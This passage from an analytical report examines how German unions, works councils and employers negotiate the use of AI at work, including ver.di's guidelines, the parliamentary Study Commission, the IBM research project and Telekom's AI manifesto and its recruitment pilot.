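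The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first prohibitions and the literacy duty took effect in February 2025. One of those prohibitions bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so a bank can no longer lawfully score the moods of its call-centre agents. The duties on high-risk systems in employment, including Article 26(7), were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Section 90 already applies, but a council that wants to rely on Article 26(7) has to check which date applies to its case.

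### The dispute over wider rights

Employers' associations think that German works councils already have enough power over AI. In its submission to parliament, *Öffentliche Anhörung des Bundestagsausschusses für Arbeit und Soziales zur betrieblichen Mitbestimmung* (2023), the digital industry association Bitkom reviewed the existing provisions on information, experts, selection and monitoring and concluded that AI required no further changes. The federal government of the time took the same view, according to DLA Piper (2024).

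Bitkom wanted to narrow the codetermination right on monitoring. The Federal Labour Court has interpreted this right broadly since 1975, so even standard office software now requires the works council's consent. Data protection law also requires companies to secure their systems by recording who has access to what. Because those records can be used to monitor employees, a company cannot install a properly secured system without a works agreement. Bitkom proposed requiring consent only when an employer actually uses data to monitor staff, or at least exempting data used for IT security.

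The other complaints are about delay and cost. Covington warns that conciliation proceedings often delay a project substantially, and the employer pays for the committee and the council's expert. Neither Covington nor Bitkom gives figures for how long projects wait or how many fail. In September 2026 employers were still complaining that much of codetermination was too slow and some of it went too far, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*. IG Metall replied a day later that works councils protect employees' health and rights and should become stronger, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026).

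Unions respond to concerns about delay by arguing that early codetermination saves effort, because a company discovers problems before it has built them into its routines. The DGB cites ifo Institute research on factories that introduced robots, which found that productivity was 30% higher in those with a works council than in those without one. This is weak evidence about office AI, because the study concerns industrial robots and companies with councils may differ from the rest in other ways. But the finding does make it harder to argue that councils generally hold technology back.

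The DGB responds to the claim that existing law suffices by arguing that good procedures exist mainly where employers choose them. It names IBM, Telekom and the city of Stuttgart among its models, but says that their example has not spread. Ernesto Klengel, the director of the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut, does not expect councils to solve the problem company by company either. In *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026), he calls for standards above company level.

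Some of this disagreement looks negotiable. Bitkom objects that the strongest codetermination right covers harmless software, while the unions object that it misses systems that reorganise people's work without monitoring them. Both objections are valid, because the right depends on whether a system can monitor employees, regardless of how much it changes their jobs. The DGB's proposed "traffic light" system, which would sort AI applications by risk, could mean less negotiation over a text editor and more over software that allocates cases.

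The DGB and Bitkom would still disagree about control. The DGB wants to turn the council's right to information about the planning of jobs, work organisation and staffing into a right of consent. Bitkom considers decisions about a business's technology, apart from monitoring, to be part of entrepreneurial freedom. Under present law, the insurer's council can object to a plan to halve the claims department and negotiate compensation for the clerks who lose their jobs. The DGB's proposal would let it refuse the plan and take the dispute to a conciliation committee.

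## How policymakers and employers responded

No ministry, employers' association or company is known to have publicly accepted or criticised the guidelines, although the OECD's catalogue entry shows that they attracted some attention abroad. The labour minister, Hubertus Heil, had an obvious opportunity to respond in December 2020, when he wrote a foreword to a research report that ver.di had published with IBM. He wanted politicians, employers, unions and researchers to define guidelines for AI at work together, and he mentioned his ministry's new AI observatory, but not the guidelines that ver.di had published for the observatory's opening nine months earlier.

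The response to ver.di's wider demands on AI is better documented. A parliamentary commission dealt with many of them, and several large companies signed agreements with similar criteria. These examples show which of the union's ideas found support, but not whether anyone took them from the guidelines.

### The Study Commission and the union's 21 demands

The Study Commission on AI published its report on 28 October 2020. Lothar Schröder and Röspel included a table of 21 ver.di demands in their selection of passages for union readers. Schröder marked each demand green if the commission agreed with the union, yellow if it partly agreed and red if it did not agree. He marked 15 green.

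The four yellow lights went to these demands:

- a fair distribution of work;
- no "digital day labourers", with stronger social insurance that platform companies would also pay into;
- a legal right to lifelong further training;
- a separate data protection law for employees.

The two red lights went to state-supported part-time training and to encouraging and protecting whistleblowers. Five of these six demands would have needed a new law or public money, and the sixth, the fair distribution of work, is too vague to judge. Several of the green demands were easier to support, because few politicians would deny that AI must meet ethical, democratic and social standards or that it should make work easier. Other green demands were more specific, such as labelling chatbots, advising works councils and involving employees as early as possible.

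The score of 15 out of 21 is weak evidence of the union's success. Schröder represented the unions on the commission, so he was grading a report he had helped to write. The table presents the result as his own view and gives no reasons for individual marks. He and Röspel also acknowledged that they chose passages partly to help with further attempts to influence lawmakers and partly according to Schröder's personal preferences.

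The commission's members disagreed more than the green lights suggest, and attached 71 dissenting statements to the report, along with six replies to those statements. A green light meant only that the commission had endorsed a demand, and parliament still had to act on it. In 2021 parliament made it easier for works councils to call in AI experts, but ver.di had asked for that before the commission existed.

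Schröder marked the demand for a compulsory check for dangers before AI comes into use with a green light. That looks generous, because the commission warned against a general suspicion of AI systems and wanted to limit requirements to high-risk applications. The demand is compatible with the commission's position if a short check only separates risky systems from harmless ones, but not if every system has to pass a full examination, which is closer to what ver.di seemed to want when it asked for thorough testing.

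The commission's conclusions on public administration were similar to two of the headings in the guidelines. Courts must be able to review how an official used discretion, so the commission concluded that authorities cannot use a system for such decisions while its reasoning remains a black box. This legal argument for explainability applies directly to the town hall staff whom ver.di represents.

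The commission also considered software that only advises an official. In its view, an authority needs a law to permit such software if the advice itself places a burden on the citizen, for example by restricting the official's freedom to decide. The case for a legal basis is stronger the more often officials can be shown to follow the recommendation. ver.di's heading on room to act and decide is also based on the observation that advice can restrict this freedom, although the union was concerned with employees rather than citizens.

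The 21 demands omit other headings, such as non-discrimination, accessibility, sustainability and data quality. The commission discussed discrimination and the environment, but Schröder's table cannot show whether it agreed with ver.di on them.

### The research project with IBM

IBM and ver.di, which regularly negotiate over pay, health and training, began to study AI together around 2019, with the labour ministry as a partner. They commissioned INPUT Consulting and researchers at Maastricht University. Fregin, Levels, de Grip and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The partners had presented first findings at a trade fair in September 2019, so the project cannot have been a response to the guidelines.

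The researchers studied working conditions but not how many jobs AI might replace. At Siemens, they interviewed employees about CARL, a chatbot the company had used in its personnel department since 2017. They found positive effects on job satisfaction and the quality of working life. CARL had changed the way people worked more than which tasks they did. The researchers thought this might change if chats with the bot replaced more phone calls, and recommended a new assessment in that case.

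Researchers ran a field experiment at Telekom's customer service company with PIA, an assistant that automates steps on service agents' computers. PIA slightly improved the service centres' performance and had no measurable effect on job satisfaction. The pandemic lockdown fell in the middle of the experiment, so the researchers corrected for it statistically.

These results support some of ver.di's criteria. Employees were more satisfied when they could help design processes, contribute ideas and train colleagues. They disliked losing sight of the whole process when an assistant handled parts of it. Fregin and colleagues therefore recommended jobs with varied tasks, a visible purpose and some autonomy, and wanted companies to develop the rules for AI with employees' representatives.

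However, the evidence is narrow because it comes from two early AI assistants in large companies that were willing to let researchers in. IBM, one of the study's two sponsors, also sells AI assistants. From the start, the study excluded cases where a company uses AI to cut staff, so it provides little evidence about them.

The report includes a joint article by Schröder, a union expert, and Andrea Martin, an IBM manager who also sat on the Study Commission. They agreed that people must keep the final say over decisions and that AI should be accessible, transparent and explainable and should not discriminate unfairly. These principles match roughly half of the headings in ver.di's guidelines, which appeared the same year. They left open which uses of AI needed additional regulation.

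The cooperation continued in "humAIn work lab", a project funded by the labour ministry from September 2020 to August 2023. Customer service employees worked with IT departments on problems that AI tools had caused them, such as training needs and workload. Müller reports that IBM and Telekom took part, and that ver.di and the BDA, the confederation of German employers' associations, helped spread the results.

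### Telekom's AI manifesto

Deutsche Telekom's agreement is the most detailed example of an employer accepting criteria like ver.di's. The company and its group works council, which represents staff across the group, signed the *KI Manifest* on 21 October 2022. It contains twelve "quality and trust factors" for AI systems that affect employees. The company must apply these factors when it buys or develops a system, which is also when ver.di wanted people to apply its guidelines.

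| Telekom's factor | Closest part of ver.di's guidelines |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Usefulness in the company's processes | Usefulness |
| Controllability | Controllability |
| Protection of personality rights | Personality rights |
| Robustness | Safety, robustness and labelling |
| Sustainability | Sustainability |
| Ergonomics | Health; accessibility, in part |
| Good work | The aim of good work by design |
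| Social acceptability | Job security and training, loosely |
| Compliance with laws and rules | None |
| Compatibility with Telekom's own AI guidelines | None |
| Appropriateness to risk | None |

Each of the first six factors closely matches a heading, and five share a word with that heading in German. Transparency and robustness appear in most ethics codes, so those matches are weak evidence. The match on "good work" is stronger evidence because it is the unions' own term, and here an employer has signed a text that uses it.

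Some of ver.di's other headings appear elsewhere in the manifesto. Employees must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, those who train a system must avoid bias, and only people may make decisions that seriously affect an employee. Anyone indirectly affected by a system's conclusions can ask for a review.

The manifesto does not cover job security. It includes a commitment to train works council members and the people responsible for AI applications, but only so that they can apply the manifesto, and none to retrain service agents whose tasks disappear. Its rule on human decisions concerns personnel matters, so it does not protect the judgement of agents who work with AI suggestions all day.

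In other respects Deutsche Telekom went further than lawmakers had at the time. Its manifesto ruled out AI that analyses or influences employees' emotions more than two years before the EU's ban took effect. It also lets whistleblowers report misuse of AI to the works council or a joint expert group without consequences for their jobs. Protection for whistleblowers was one of the two demands Schröder had marked red in 2020. ver.di wanted to ban the use of biometric data, but Deutsche Telekom allows it if a works agreement permits it.

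#### How the expert group works

The joint expert group has four permanent members from each side. It makes a recommendation whenever a system poses a high risk to employees, and either side can call on it if they disagree about how risky a system is. Each side must vote as a block, and unlike a conciliation committee under the Works Constitution Act, the group has no neutral chair, so neither side can be outvoted. A works council that cannot reach agreement in the group therefore still needs its legal rights.

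The manifesto's procedure is otherwise similar to the eleven-phase model in the Bund-Verlag handbook. Each system must have a profile covering its data sources, its ability to draw conclusions on its own and a proposed risk level. During testing, the company must analyse hazards with the affected employees, and works councils can demand an extra check if a system seems to be going wrong. If a system falls unacceptably short of the twelve factors, that is a reason to examine technical changes and alternatives, but the manifesto does not oblige the company to abandon it.

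#### Influence or resemblance?

No source shows that the manifesto drew on ver.di's guidelines. It refers to EU law and to Telekom's supplier code, AI guidelines and agreement on IT systems, but not to ver.di's guidelines. Müller presented the manifesto to a union audience in 2023 as an example of good practice and did not say it resulted from the union's guidelines.

Schröder was a member of Telekom's supervisory board in 2020, chaired its data protection advisory board and co-wrote the handbook with the eleven phases. Ideas could therefore have passed from the union to Telekom or from Telekom to the handbook, and the similarities fit either explanation.

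The role of Telekom's works council is better documented. In *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement*, a portrait for the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, Bargmann (2025) reports that Telekom wrote its own AI guidelines in 2018 largely without the group works council. The council was more interested in how AI would affect employees, and that concern led to the manifesto. Haipeter et al. (2024) also report that the council's codetermination had important effects on how Telekom introduced AI. Both accounts suggest that Telekom adopted the criteria because the council had the power to negotiate.

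#### A test in recruitment

By September 2025 the expert group had checked five AI applications already in use. Bargmann describes how Telekom and its works council negotiated over AI for filling vacancies. The company had about 4,000 unfilled posts in 2024. Recruiters needed six working days to draw up a shortlist and around 40 more to choose someone, by which time applicants had often looked elsewhere. Telekom decided to introduce Eightfold, a system that compares job requirements with people's qualifications and suggests candidates.

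Negotiations took 20 days, spread over several months from the summer of 2023, and led to a pilot agreement in early 2024. Under the agreement, the system may only make recommendations, and it may not use age, sex or disability in its matching, even though it stores such data. The ban also prevents the system from favouring women or disabled applicants where company rules call for it, so recruiters must apply those rules themselves when they make the final choice. Telekom can make Eightfold permanent only after an evaluation and further negotiations.

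The two sides agreed on most of the content but argued about the rights of local works councils and the group council's wish for its own access to the system. Management objected that councils with such access rarely used it. Bargmann concedes that many council members still lack the technical skills, which makes a right to inspect a system less useful than it seems.

Bargmann also doubts that leaving the final decision to a human guarantees much control. If software has carried out every earlier step, a recruiter may have little basis for disagreeing with it and may struggle to justify a different choice that turns out badly. Another weakness is that the agreement states that Eightfold is not meant to monitor individual performance but exempts skills analysis and the forecasts based on it, which are the system's purpose. A company can therefore accept the union's criteria in principle without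 settling the hardest part of them.

### The agreements at IBM and Ergo

IBM's group works council was negotiating its own AI agreement with the company when ver.di published the guidelines. By mid-May 2020, the council and IBM had worked out the basic structure but had not finished the agreement. According to the council's account in the research report with ver.di, the agreement would ban systems in the highest risk class, such as software that decides on individual personnel measures, with no option to approve them on conditions.

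The council also wanted employees to know which AI systems the company used, and wanted works councils to be able to trace how the algorithms worked. It expected this to be difficult in a company that divides its work across the world. A small board of AI experts, including people from the personnel department and the works council, would advise everyone involved in introducing a system.

According to the account, the council drew its criteria from statements by IBM, the EU and other opinion leaders, which it wanted to turn into concrete promises to employees. Its reading list consists of two IBM papers and the EU expert group's ethics guidelines. It does not include ver.di's guidelines, although ver.di co-published the report. The council may have chosen the employer's own published principles because it could hold the employer to them more easily than to a union's. The agreement had been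 concluded by 2023, when ver.di presented it as a model in an online event and Müller included it in her slides. Its final terms may differ from the plans of May 2020.

Ver.di negotiated and signed a collective agreement with the insurance group Ergo to create a "social framework". The works council separately agreed a procedure with management for introducing AI. Ergo had started using AI in 2019 to check invoices and select sickness benefit claims that needed a second medical examination.

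At Ergo, ver.di could turn its ideas into binding rules most directly, because it did not need a works council to adopt them on its behalf. But Müller's slides name the two agreements without giving any of their clauses, and the underlying report is a ver.di publication. The slides show that a large insurer was willing to negotiate about AI, but not how many of the thirteen headings ended up in the contract.

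All these companies are large, and most already had experienced works councils, so they are a poor guide to what a medium-sized firm would accept. Employers' associations have nonetheless taken an interest in such agreements. In February 2026 the digital industry association Bitkom, which opposes wider codetermination rights, published *KI und Mitbestimmung*, a guide to the main elements of a works agreement on AI. Helping members negotiate under the present law is consistent with opposing its extension.

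### Agreement and disagreement in late 2026

On 10 November 2026 ver.di and Fraunhofer IAO, a research institute for work and organisation, published a joint position paper, *Gute Arbeit mit KI*. It presents ten guiding theses on how companies can use AI's potential and still provide good working conditions. Its subtitle calls for involving employees and strengthening innovation. ver.di issued its criteria alone in 2020 but now shares them with an institute that advises companies, which may make them easier for managers to accept. However, the institute is neither an employer nor a public authority, so its support does not commit employers or public authorities to anything.

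In early December the employers' confederation BDA and the trade union confederation DGB agreed on the opportunities of AI for the economy but not on the role of codetermination, according to the news report *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). Neither side had to give up much to welcome AI's benefits, since unions and employers had already done so together in the IBM project. The new codetermination rules that the DGB wanted would have limited what BDA members could decide alone.
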